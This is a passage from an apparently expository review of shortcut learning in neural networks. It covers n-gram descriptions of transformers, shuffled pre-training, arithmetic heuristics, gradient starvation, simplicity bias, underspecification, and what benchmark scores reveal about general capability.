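| Replaces it with a wildcard | the (any token) dog | 500 | 50 | 10% |

Dropping "tired" makes the rule match "the" directly before "dog". Replacing "tired" with a wildcard makes the rule match phrases like "the brown dog" and "the furry dog". Both changes lose the information that the dog is tired, but they leave many more examples to count.

Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and one with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia. At each position in some new text, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's and checked whether both had the same top choice. They did for 79% of positions in TinyStories and 68% in Wikipedia. With fewer kinds of rule to pick from, the match was lower:

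| Rules available | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule, which uses the longest recent phrase found in the training text | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Best rule that keeps an unbroken run of recent tokens | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| Best rule that keeps or drops each token | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| Best rule of any kind, including wildcards | 78.9% | 67.7% |

Only the first row describes a procedure that could run without the transformer. In the other rows, Nguyen picks a rule for each position after seeing the transformer's prediction, so a longer list offers more chances of a match. Nguyen counts 378 rules in the full list, although the paper's way of counting rules for shorter contexts appears to give 610. Replacing the transformer would require a way to pick the right rule without seeing its prediction, and such a method would be very unlikely to pick as well as one that uses the prediction.

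The 79% and 68% are therefore best treated as a rough ceiling on what these rules could achieve. The ceiling is only rough because Nguyen chose rules by how closely they matched all the transformer's probabilities, not just its top choice. Nguyen makes a similar point by calling the rules descriptions of the predictions, not explanations.

The matches are not trivial, because the best rule's probabilities also moved closer to the transformer's as Nguyen added rules. A list with one rule for every word in the vocabulary, each predicting only that word, would always contain the transformer's top choice, but its probabilities would usually be far off. Nguyen's rules still left a considerable gap. On average, matching the transformer's prediction would require moving about 27% of the best rule's probability to other tokens in TinyStories and 39% in Wikipedia.

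The transformers were also small. The match on TinyStories hardly changed between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, but this is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger. Nguyen accepts that the best language models go well beyond such rules, since no literal pattern of tokens would be enough to write a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

### From short phrases to longer ones

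Simple rules describe a model better at some stages of training than at others. In Nguyen's experiments, the transformer's predictions at first moved closer to the rules in general. They then moved away from rules that use four tokens or fewer, while still approaching those that use six or seven.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found a similar progression in more than 1,400 snapshots of models taken during training. Early in training, the models' predictions correlated most strongly with the overall frequency of each word, then with two-word sequences, and then with longer ones. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and included two non-transformer designs, Mamba and RWKV, but only in small versions.

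Just three quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in the log probability that models gave to a word: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and how close its meaning is to that of the words before it. The 98% figure comes from early in training, when the models' predictions mostly reflected which words are common. The share of variance explained later fell sharply but stayed above 50%.

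It fell most in the largest models, which were also starting to do better than the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. This suggests that their advantage came from something the three quantities don't measure. The 50% that remains is weak evidence that a model works by counting phrases, because common phrases are common in new text too, and any good predictor of English will agree with the counts to some extent.

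Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built an n-gram model with no fixed length. It finds the longest phrase at the end of the context that also occurs in its training text, which had 360 billion tokens in this test, and predicts the next token from counts of what followed that phrase. It correctly predicted 47% of the tokens in human-written documents, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. When the matching phrase was at least 15 tokens long, it was right more than 75% of the time.

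The count-based model was good at finishing words such as "hippopotamus", stock phrases such as "born in" and names such as "Trinity College". It was bad at producing the first token of a name, which often requires knowing a fact. Neural models don't simply reproduce its counts. When Llama 2, a neural model from Meta, gave the actual next token a very low probability, the counts favoured that token more than 20% of the time.

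An n-gram model can also take its counts from the prompt instead of the training data. In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave transformers sample strings from a randomly generated artificial language and had them produce more. An n-gram model that counted sequences in the prompt closely approximated the transformers' predictions, and some of the transformers' internal components had specialised in this kind of counting. Simple rules are therefore not always shortcuts, since this one worked for languages that were not in the training data.

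### Why a high match says little about reasoning

Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, because much of any text consists of the ends of words, the second halves of phrases, and small words that grammar almost determines. Even using only the previous token, Nguyen's rules matched the TinyStories transformer's top choice 30% of the time.

A few tokens are much harder to predict, and a model's competence may depend mostly on them. In the sentence "Multiplying both sides by 4 gives x = 28", a model could produce nearly everything except the two numbers from familiarity with how people write about algebra. Suppose ten tokens in a 200-token solution depend on working something out. A list of rules that matched the model on the other 190 and missed all ten would match it on 95% of tokens but would not solve the problem.

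Small differences also add up over a text. If a rule list matched a model's choice 79% of the time, independently at each token, it would reproduce a 20-token sentence less than 1% of the time. Real matches aren't independent, but when a rule list generates text, its earlier errors also become part of the input for later predictions.

A mismatch between a rule's prediction and the model's also doesn't show that the model is reasoning. When a story introduces a child, dozens of names may be equally good, and a transformer and a rule could easily choose different ones. An average over all tokens includes such cases, so it would be more informative to measure the match only on tokens that determine whether an answer is right.

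### Pre-training on shuffled sentences

Another way to measure how much of a model's performance comes from simple statistics is to train it on text that contains little else. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) did this with RoBERTa in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*. Models like RoBERTa are pre-trained on a large amount of general text, then fine-tuned on examples of a particular task. The researchers shuffled the words within every sentence of the pre-training text, so that no word stayed in its original position, but fine-tuned the model on normal sentences.

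For comparison, they also trained a version on normal text but removed its position embeddings, the numbers that tell the network where each token is. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Task | Normal pre-training | Shuffled pre-training | No position embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (inference) | 86.1 | 82.6 | 63.4 |
| SST-2 (positive or negative reviews) | 93.8 | 90.4 | 83.2 |
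| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 92.5 | 89.1 | 77.6 |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 94.5 | 89.7 | 57.2 |

Shuffling lowered scores by only 3.3 points on average across the tasks measured by accuracy. The drop was under five points even on PAWS, whose designers made sentence pairs by swapping words within sentences so that models would need word order to do well.

Either these tasks hardly require word order, or the models learned enough about it during fine-tuning. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning sentences too. Accuracy fell only slightly on QNLI and on a test of duplicate questions, so those tasks mostly don't require word order. It fell noticeably on the other tasks, with one of the largest drops on PAWS, so on these tasks the models had been learning about word order from the fine-tuning examples.

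The researchers also tested whether the models, before any fine-tuning, gave a higher probability to the correct form of a verb, singular or plural, when another noun stood between the verb and its subject. The normal model was right 91% of the time and the shuffled one 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model could therefore have a poor grasp of grammar after pre-training and still score close to a normal model on the benchmarks. The result concerns the benchmarks as much as the models, because researchers had cited high scores on them as a sign that pre-training teaches a model how sentences are built.

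The shuffled text still contained some information about word order. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) point out that Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, which kept the pieces of a long word together and in order. In short sentences, some neighbouring words also stayed next to each other by chance. A simple classifier given only the shuffled model's internal representations of two words correctly identified which came first in a normal sentence 65% to 72% of the time. It was right about 81% of the time with the normal model and little more than half the time with the model that had no position embeddings.

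Ravishankar and colleagues also tested the models on harder tasks. One requires working out who "he" is in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". On six tasks that depend more on context, the shuffled model scored an average of 8.1 points below the normal one. The gap was especially large on two datasets whose makers had filtered out items that a model could solve from superficial cues.

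Word order often matters little, partly because people can usually guess it from the words. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) reports that randomly reordering the input lowered scores on nearly all the tasks in GLUE, a popular collection of language tests, but that the drop was small or absent when a language model first rearranged the words into their most likely order. Sinha and colleagues object that grammar is about the actual order, not the most likely one. Nobody can recover "The judge called the lawyer" from its shuffled words, because "The lawyer called the judge" is just as likely. BERT scored 0% on pairs like this in HANS.

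### A bag of heuristics for arithmetic

None of these experiments shows what happens inside a model while it computes an answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, as they completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used a method called activation patching:

1. Run the model on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and record the activity of each component.
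2. Run it on "226 − 68 =", but replace one component's activity with the recorded activity.
3. Measure how much the probability of 158 falls and the probability of 38 rises.

A large change means that the component matters for the answer. The components that mattered accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these prompts. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for the model to do well on each type of operation.

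Most of these neurons respond to a recognisable pattern in the numbers. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of just one number, such as whether it is even. No single neuron identifies 158, but many each add a little to its score, and together they usually give it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", as opposed to an algorithm like the column subtraction that children learn.

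To check that the patterns matter, the researchers sorted the neurons into types and switched off one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on prompts that fitted the type, and usually fell less on other prompts. The model kept most of its accuracy because each answer depends on several types at once. In a more targeted test on Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen to suit each prompt, reduced accuracy almost to zero, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons did much less damage. The result was the same from the earliest training snapshot in which the model was good at arithmetic, so the heuristics probably didn't replace an earlier method.

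This is strong evidence about how these models handle short arithmetic problems, but its scope is narrow. The researchers devised the types by looking at the neurons, and someone else might have sorted them differently. They also used only numbers that the models process as single tokens (up to 1,000 for Llama 3). As they acknowledge, a model that reads one digit at a time might use a different method, perhaps one closer to column arithmetic.

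The rules are not all local cues, either. A neuron that responds to the size of the result has to combine both numbers. Crude rules can also be precise in combination. A rule that the result lies between 150 and 180 leaves 31 possible answers, and adding a rule that it is even leaves 16. This does not settle whether enough such rules would amount to a general capability. On the problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong, the neurons that should have promoted the right answer gave it slightly less support. A lack of applicable rules did not cause these mistakes.

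### The middle step of a two-step question

A model can answer "In which country was the author of *Don Quixote* born?" by identifying Cervantes and then recalling where he was born, or it can take a shortcut from "Don Quixote" to "Spain", since the two often appear together. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on which of these happens when a model answers without writing out its reasoning, and describes evidence for both.

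Biran and colleagues (2024) found that a model's early layers identify the middle term (here, Cervantes) and that later layers use it to find the answer. Many errors occurred because the model completed the first step too late. Copying activity from a later layer into an earlier one and rerunning the layers after it corrected some of these errors, which is good evidence that the middle step contributes to the answer. However, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 models reliably recalled the middle term but often failed to apply it.

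Other experiments found shortcuts. Ju and colleagues (2024) identified neurons that link the first term directly to the answer. Yang and colleagues (2025) found that models represented the middle term internally when they reasoned in two steps, but not on questions prone to the shortcut. Removing the shortcuts cut performance by a factor of nearly three.

Pan and colleagues conclude that much of the models' apparent reasoning ability is illusory. The result supports this for many of the answers the models originally got right, but about a third of their performance remained without the shortcuts. Questions without shortcuts may also be harder because terms that rarely appear together tend to be obscure.

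Training data seems to affect which method a model learns. Wang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch on artificial facts and on conclusions that each combine two of those facts. The transformers first memorised the conclusions and only much later began to derive them. They began sooner when the training data contained more conclusions for each fact.

These findings matter less for models that reason in writing, because a model that has written "The author is Cervantes" can read the middle step from its own text.

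### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

The clearest example of a model predicting accurately without learning the underlying rule comes from simulated planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance in position.

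The researchers wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravitation:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between a planet and its sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict this force, assuming that a model that already used the law would need few examples. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

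They then fine-tuned it on thousands of solar systems and used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. As a check, they did the same with a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and the procedure recovered the correct law every time.

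Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. But a program that searches for formulas will return something arbitrary if the predictions are bad enough. The five formulas are therefore better evidence that the transformer had not learned Newton's law than that it had learned five other laws.

Predicting the orbits did not require the law. The simulated planets don't affect one another, so each follows a fixed ellipse, and a model that worked out the ellipse from the first few positions could predict the rest. Fitting an ellipse is neither local nor shallow, and it is close to what Kepler did before Newton explained why it works. The transformer may have learned something like this, and the force experiment would not reveal it.

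Another, more technical objection is that the transformer could not infer a planet's mass from the positions, because the mass affects the force on the planet but has almost no effect on its orbit. The researchers allowed for this by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the experiment on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the transformer failed again.

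*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the law of gravitation did not emerge, a question the original experiments left open. The network's design may be part of the reason. Vafa and colleagues cite Lemos and colleagues (2023), who did recover the law from orbits, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

The same paper's experiments with Othello give a better idea of what models learn instead. In Othello, players place and flip black and white pieces on a board. The researchers trained several kinds of network on lists of moves, and the networks' top predictions were legal moves about 90% of the time. They then fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board from the moves. It often got some of the pieces wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had apparently learned enough about the board to predict the next move,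 which was all that its training had rewarded. Networks that treated different boards as interchangeable were worse at learning new tasks, such as judging which colour had more pieces.

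## Why training favours easy cues

Training on MultiNLI gives a model as little reason to go beyond word matching as the Othello networks had to learn the whole board. McCoy and colleagues counted the training examples that support or contradict each of their three rules:

| Rule | Examples where the rule is right | Examples where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 |
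| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 |

Each row includes the examples in the rows below it. The overlap rule is right in 89% of the cases it covers. The 261 exceptions are weak evidence against it, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could keep the overlap rule and learn a second rule that such pairs are contradictions, which would leave 128 exceptions among roughly 390,000 training examples.

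These counts explain why a model loses little by keeping the rule, but not why it learns the rule, since the strict version covers fewer than 1% of the examples. Models may instead learn a looser version, in which more shared words make entailment more likely.

### How one cue starves another

A small calculation shows what happens when a model learns an easy cue first. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and so are two cues. The easy cue matches the label 95% of the time and the harder cue always does. The model computes

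score = A × (easy cue) + B × (harder cue)

and training adjusts A and B to reduce the usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy:

loss = log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y × score

The gradient is the direction and strength of the adjustment each example produces. For B, its strength is 1 / (1 + e^m), which is also the probability the model gives to the wrong label. An example the model already gets right with confidence therefore has almost no effect on B.

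At the start, A and B are both zero and every example pushes B up with a strength of 0.5. If the model then learns only the easy cue, its loss is lowest when A is about 2.94, where it trusts the cue with 95% probability:

| | Share of examples | Push on B at the start | Push on B after learning the easy cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cue is right | 95% | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Easy cue is wrong | 5% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
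| Average | | 0.50 | 0.095 |

The loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.20, and the average gradient towards the harder cue has fallen by four fifths. Half of the remaining gradient comes from the 5% of examples where the easy cue fails.

The model learns the easy cue first if the harder cue's signal is weaker. If that signal were a tenth as strong, the harder cue's contribution to the score would initially grow about 90 times more slowly. The model would still eventually rely on the harder cue, because the easy cue is sometimes wrong and only the harder one can bring the loss to zero. If the easy cue were always right, training would strengthen the harder cue less and less as the model learned the easy one, and the harder cue would contribute only 1% as much.

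*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones, "gradient starvation". In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) defined it more generally, saying that feature i starves feature j if making i stronger in the data lowers the trained network's response to j. They proved that this happens when two features differ in strength and the same examples contain both. The proof assumes two labels and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its parameters.

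They also tested a remedy on the task of telling coloured handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training examples. The digit's shape could predict at most 75% of labels, because the dataset's designers had made a quarter of them wrong. In the test data, colour matched the label only 10% of the time. A normally trained network scored 23.7% on this data, and one trained on grey digits scored 73.0%.

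A penalty on large output scores keeps the network from becoming so confident about colour that it stops learning. With the penalty, the test score rose to 68.4%, and the network learned shape as well as colour. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty using the test conditions, so the result shows that the training data contained enough information to learn shape, but not that a designer could have found the right strength without knowing about the problem. Colour was also a better predictor than shape in training, so this is not a case of a network using an easy cue instead of a more accurate one.

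Pezeshki and colleagues compare this to a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. A network can learn to follow the arrows or learn to play chess, and once it follows the arrows, it has nothing more to learn from the book. They also point out that starvation can be useful, because ignoring the weaker cues may prevent overfitting if the dominant cue still works in deployment.

### Simplicity bias

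Networks sometimes prefer an easy cue even when a harder one is more accurate. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which they could measure how simple each feature was by the number of cuts needed to separate the labels. A linear feature needs one cut, while a "7-slab" feature, whose labels alternate across seven bands, needs six.

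The researchers tested which features a trained network used by shuffling a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its connection with the label but leaves everything else unchanged. When every feature was perfectly predictive, the networks relied only on the simplest one. Shuffling it reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the others had no effect, even with 249 complex features and one simple one. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn and use the complex ones.

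In another experiment, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph, always a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard image networks trained on these pictures used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In these experiments the simple feature was always right, so using other features could not have improved accuracy. A stronger test used a linear feature that could give at most 95% accuracy, alongside 7-slab features that could each give 100%. Networks with one or two hidden layers scored about 95% on new data, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled the linear feature. A search over learning rates and three other training settings did not help.

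According to the calculation above, the exceptions should eventually have pushed these networks towards the better features. This didn't happen, apparently because the networks memorised most of the exceptions, and an exception stops pushing a network once it has been memorised. The networks got 98% to nearly 100% of the training examples right, which the linear feature could not have achieved.

How far this extends to ordinary data is uncertain. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that such experiments use partly artificial datasets because nobody has a general, rigorous definition of a "feature". The paper's own account is rigorous but covers only networks with one hidden layer.

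### Predictive features and available ones

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties that the term "easy cue" conflates. Predictivity is how often a feature points to the right label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They varied the two independently by turning a pair of hidden numbers into 100 input values, and made one number more available by scaling up its contribution to those values.

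They then compared each network's reliance on the more available feature with that of a statistically optimal classifier, because some reliance on a less predictive feature can be optimal. The networks relied on the more available feature more than the optimal classifier did. In one set of experiments, the core feature predicted the correct label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. Networks with more layers were more biased towards the shortcut.

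Linear networks were much less biased than those with nonlinear units. A likely reason is that a linear model can give a faint feature a larger weight, and when the two classes overlap, as they did here, only one set of weights minimises the loss. For a simple nonlinear network, Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate condition for relying more on the shortcut than on the core feature:

a_shortcut × μ_shortcut > a_core × μ_core

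Here a is the strength of a feature's signal, and μ, which increases with predictivity, measures how far apart the feature places the two classes. By this formula, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time beats a core feature that is right 90% of the time if the shortcut's signal is more than 1.24 times as strong. A shortcut that is right only 60% of the time needs a signal about five times as strong as the core feature's.

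Size has a similar effect in pictures. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. The network favoured the larger object even when its colour was less predictive. They also trained it to classify birds on land and water backgrounds. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches of the background or its colour, improved accuracy on pictures where the background was misleading. This fits the example of cows on grass, where the pasture usually fills more of the picture than the cow.

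A shortcut's availability and its predictiveness are harder to separate on natural data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its own measure of availability rises as the shortcut becomes more predictive.

### When training moves past an easy cue

Exceptions matter most when the alternative is a cue that never fails. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, laid artificial textures over small photographs from ten categories and varied how often the texture matched the category. They took seven fixed ways of representing pictures, most of them from pre-trained networks, and trained a simple classifier on each. They then tested the classifiers on pictures with the wrong texture:

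| Texture matched the category in training | Named the object | Named the texture's category |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 57% | 5% |
| 50% | 51% | 18% |
| 75% | 45% | 29% |
| 100% | 11% | 86% |

Most of the damage came between 75% and 100%. Blurring or otherwise degrading the training pictures did not help if the texture was still enough to identify the answer.

The researchers emphasise how reliable a cue is early in learning, but their other results suggest that later training matters more. When they trained whole networks, those that had started with uninformative textures named the object in 31% of the conflict pictures. This fell to 5% after one further pass through data with highly predictive textures, and to zero after 48 passes.

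Training can also move a model from an easier method to a harder one. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers on two million arithmetic problems with a written middle step, such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The answer is 96 because the numbers wrap around at 97. A model can get the answer from the middle step, which takes one operation, or from the original problem, which takes two. To tell which it uses, the researchers changed the number in the middle step and checked whether the answer changed.

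With error-free training data, both methods work perfectly, and the models used the middle step. In this case simplicity bias favoured the intended solution. The researchers then corrupted some of the middle steps but kept the final answers correct. With errors in 10% of the middle steps and 1% of the problems, the model relied on the middle step at first. Later its answers became almost random when the step and the problem disagreed, and in the end it ignored the step. When the researchers made skipping the step harder by adding an operation to the problem, the models tolerated more errors before they began to skip it.

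This matches the prediction of the two-cue calculation and is the opposite of what Shah and colleagues found. One likely reason is that a small transformer could not memorise the random errors among two million examples, so the exceptions kept pushing it towards the more accurate method. The studies differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### Equal scores, different rules

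The training data often don't determine which rule a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source. Which model it produces then depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers used to set the network's starting weights.

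They distinguish this from cases where a misleading cue improves the score. For example, doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions they consider suspicious. A network that uses the marks will score higher on photographs of these lesions than one that doesn't, so every well-trained network should learn to use them. By contrast, if the procedure is underspecified, identically trained networks should fail in different ways.

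In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI. All started from the same pre-trained network, and only the order of the examples and the starting values of the final layer varied. The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MultiNLI items, but between 0% and 66% on the HANS items that swap subject and object. BERT's 0% in the original HANS study was therefore one result from a wide range.

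The copies varied widely in only one of the six main parts of HANS, the counterexamples to the overlap rule, where scores ranged from 5% to 55%. Even the best copy did only modestly better than guessing on the swaps. The training data therefore pushed all the copies towards word matching, and chance determined how far each one went. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work finding that the copies that relied on word matching and those that generalised better lie in separate basins of the loss. Small improvements from one basin would not lead to the other.

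D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with five separately pre-trained versions of a larger BERT, each fine-tuned 20 times. The results also depended on the pre-training run, and MultiNLI scores were almost unrelated to HANS scores, with a rank correlation of 0.07. Choosing the model with the best MultiNLI score would therefore have been an unreliable way to find the one that relied least on word overlap.

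### Whether every predictive word is suspect

If training exploits any cue that predicts the label, designers might try to remove all of them. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that no single word should predict the label in a test of language understanding. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but it can also appear in sarcastic or negated sentences, and a competent reader considers the context. They accept that using the word is sensible if the goal is only to classify real reviews, but they object to treating success at this as evidence of understanding.

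They model biased writing as a process of rejection. A writer thinks of examples in which a word appears equally often with two labels, but discards a share r of those that pair the word with the less expected label. Among the examples that remain, the probability of the expected label given the word is

p = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.1, p is 52.6% instead of 50%. More data from the same writers will not change this bias, but will make it easier to detect. It can't be detected in 100 examples containing the word, but is clear in 10,000.

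Using a statistical test based on this model, Gardner and colleagues found that a very large number of words in SNLI predict the label, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "near". When they gave a trained model single words as input, it assigned the associated label 8 to 15 points more probability for strongly predictive words than for weakly predictive ones. Single words are unusual input, though, so this doesn't show how much the words matter in full sentences.

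Jacob Eisenstein replied in *Informativeness and Invariance* that a correlation between a word and a label is a poor guide to whether the word is a problem. A director's name, for instance, may predict a review's verdict without affecting it. Conversely, if reviewers write "not good" and "not bad" equally often, "not" predicts nothing, yet removing it from either phrase reverses the meaning. Almost every word will correlate with the label to some extent, so Eisenstein concluded that researchers need to know the subject to identify which correlations threaten a model's reliability.

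Eisenstein's argument is stronger when the aim is to diagnose models. *UNMASK* reports that BERT used several of MultiNLI's contradiction cues that did not affect RoBERTa, although both models had trained on the same examples. In sentiment classification, its method found no exploited cues. Gardner and colleagues' standard is more useful for designing tests, because if a test meets it, a model can't pass by relying on single words, though it could still rely on pairs of words.

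### More data, larger models and pre-training

More data from the same source doesn't change the ratio of examples that support the cue to exceptions. It may still help by making the exceptions harder to memorise, as the arithmetic experiment suggests. Deliberately adding exceptions has a more direct effect, as when McCoy and colleagues added HANS examples to BERT's training data.

Larger models don't remove the ambiguity either. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 and 30 copies of a much larger network that had first learned from about 300 million pictures. The larger network was far more accurate on both heavily pixelated pictures (56% against 20%) and pictures with reduced contrast (46% against 9%). Its copies varied less in accuracy than ResNet-50's on the pixelated pictures, but more than twice as much on the low-contrast ones.

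Pre-training can make the harder features more available before a model sees the task. This may be why RoBERTa, which had more pre-training than BERT, was less affected by some cues. But pre-training doesn't help much if the easy cue never fails in the later training data. Although most of the representations in the texture experiment came from pre-trained networks, the classifiers still followed the texture when it had always been right. When the texture was unreliable, they did best with representations that made the object's shape easy to extract.

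Writing out intermediate steps can make the intended method easier, because each step needs only a simple rule. Writing them out stops helping if the steps in the training data are unreliable and the model can reach the answer without them. Wang and colleagues studied models trained to imitate written examples, so their results may not apply to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to practice problems.

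The theory is furthest from practice for large language models. The proofs concern two features, two labels and networks whose internal features hardly change during training. Large language models learn new internal features and predict many thousands of tokens in varied text. A phrase that determines the next word in one context will often mislead in another, so exceptions to any one easy cue may be common enough that models keep learning better ones. That would fit the shift researchers have observed during training from short phrases to longer ones. But the theory can't yet predict how many exceptions a model of a given size needs before it stops relying on a particular cue.

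## What test scores show about general capability

Theory can't yet predict when a model will stop relying on an easy cue, so people judge models by how they behave, and above all by how they score. The argument from a high score to a general capability has three premises:

1. The score is a fair count of the model's correct answers.
2. The model found those answers by using the ability that the test's designers wanted to measure.
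3. A model that can use this ability on the test's items can also use it in the other cases that the capability's name covers.

Lucky guesses and faulty answer keys, like those physicists found in Humanity's Last Exam, count against the first premise. Cue-conflict tests, swapped images and audits for solution hacking provide evidence for or against the second. Underspecification could undermine the third, because models with equal scores on familiar items can differ widely on unfamiliar ones.

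Partial-input baselines don't contradict any of the three premises. People often believe the second because they assume no easier method would have earned the score, and the baselines only remove that reason. Even when evidence refutes a premise, the conclusion may still be true. For example, a model may be able to read even if it guessed its way through a badly made reading test.

### What each passed item is worth

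Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far a test result should change someone's mind between two hypotheses:

new odds = old odds × P(result if the model is a general solver) / P(result if it is a cue-follower)

Suppose a general solver and a cue-follower both pass 90% of ordinary items. On counterexamples, where the cue points to a wrong answer, the general solver still passes 90%, but the cue-follower passes only 10%.

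| Result | General solver | Cue-follower | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes an ordinary item | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Fails an ordinary item | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Passes a counterexample | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Fails a counterexample | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1/9 |

A model's score on a thousand ordinary items, whether high or low, doesn't change the odds that it is a general solver rather than a cue-follower. Passing three counterexamples multiplies those odds by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729. Someone who initially thought a cue-follower was 100 times as likely as a general solver should now think a general solver is about seven times as likely as a cue-follower.

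The 729 is right only if the results are independent, meaning that a cue-follower that passes one counterexample is no more likely to pass the next. Items from one template are not independent. Every HANS pair that swaps subject and object requires the same exception to the word-matching rule, so a model that has learned the exception for judges and lawyers has probably learned it for doctors and actors too. In the extreme case, each kind of model passes either all the items from a template or none of them. Three passes, or a thousand, are then exactly as probable as one and multiply the odds by only 9. HANS has 30,000 pairs but only 30 templates, so its weight as evidence is probably closer to that of 30 independent items than to that of 30,000.

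The calculation also compares only two hypotheses. Passing three items slightly favours a model that answers "not entailed" to everything over the general solver, and only the other half of HANS, where the correct answer is "entailed", would distinguish the two. No set of items can rule out a rule that answers all of them correctly, whether or not anyone has thought of that rule.

*Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) tested whether targeted items are more useful in practice. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on Amazon reviews 100 times, changing only the random seed, and the resulting models had similar accuracy on ordinary reviews. The researchers then tested the models on small sets of items, with each set targeting one of eight abilities. Scores on these sets were a strong signal of how well a model would do on data from other sources.

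### Competence, performance and trying

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, a creature's knowledge or ability, from performance, what it does when tested. A native speaker who gets lost in a sentence with four nested clauses still knows the grammar, but has run out of working memory. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should make the same distinction for machines.

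His examples come from infants and apes. Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity. Yet at a puppet show they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they drop toys because they have poor control of their hands. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but this could be because of their vocal tracts. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words but never the grammar, which makes it much more likely that he lacked the competence for language.

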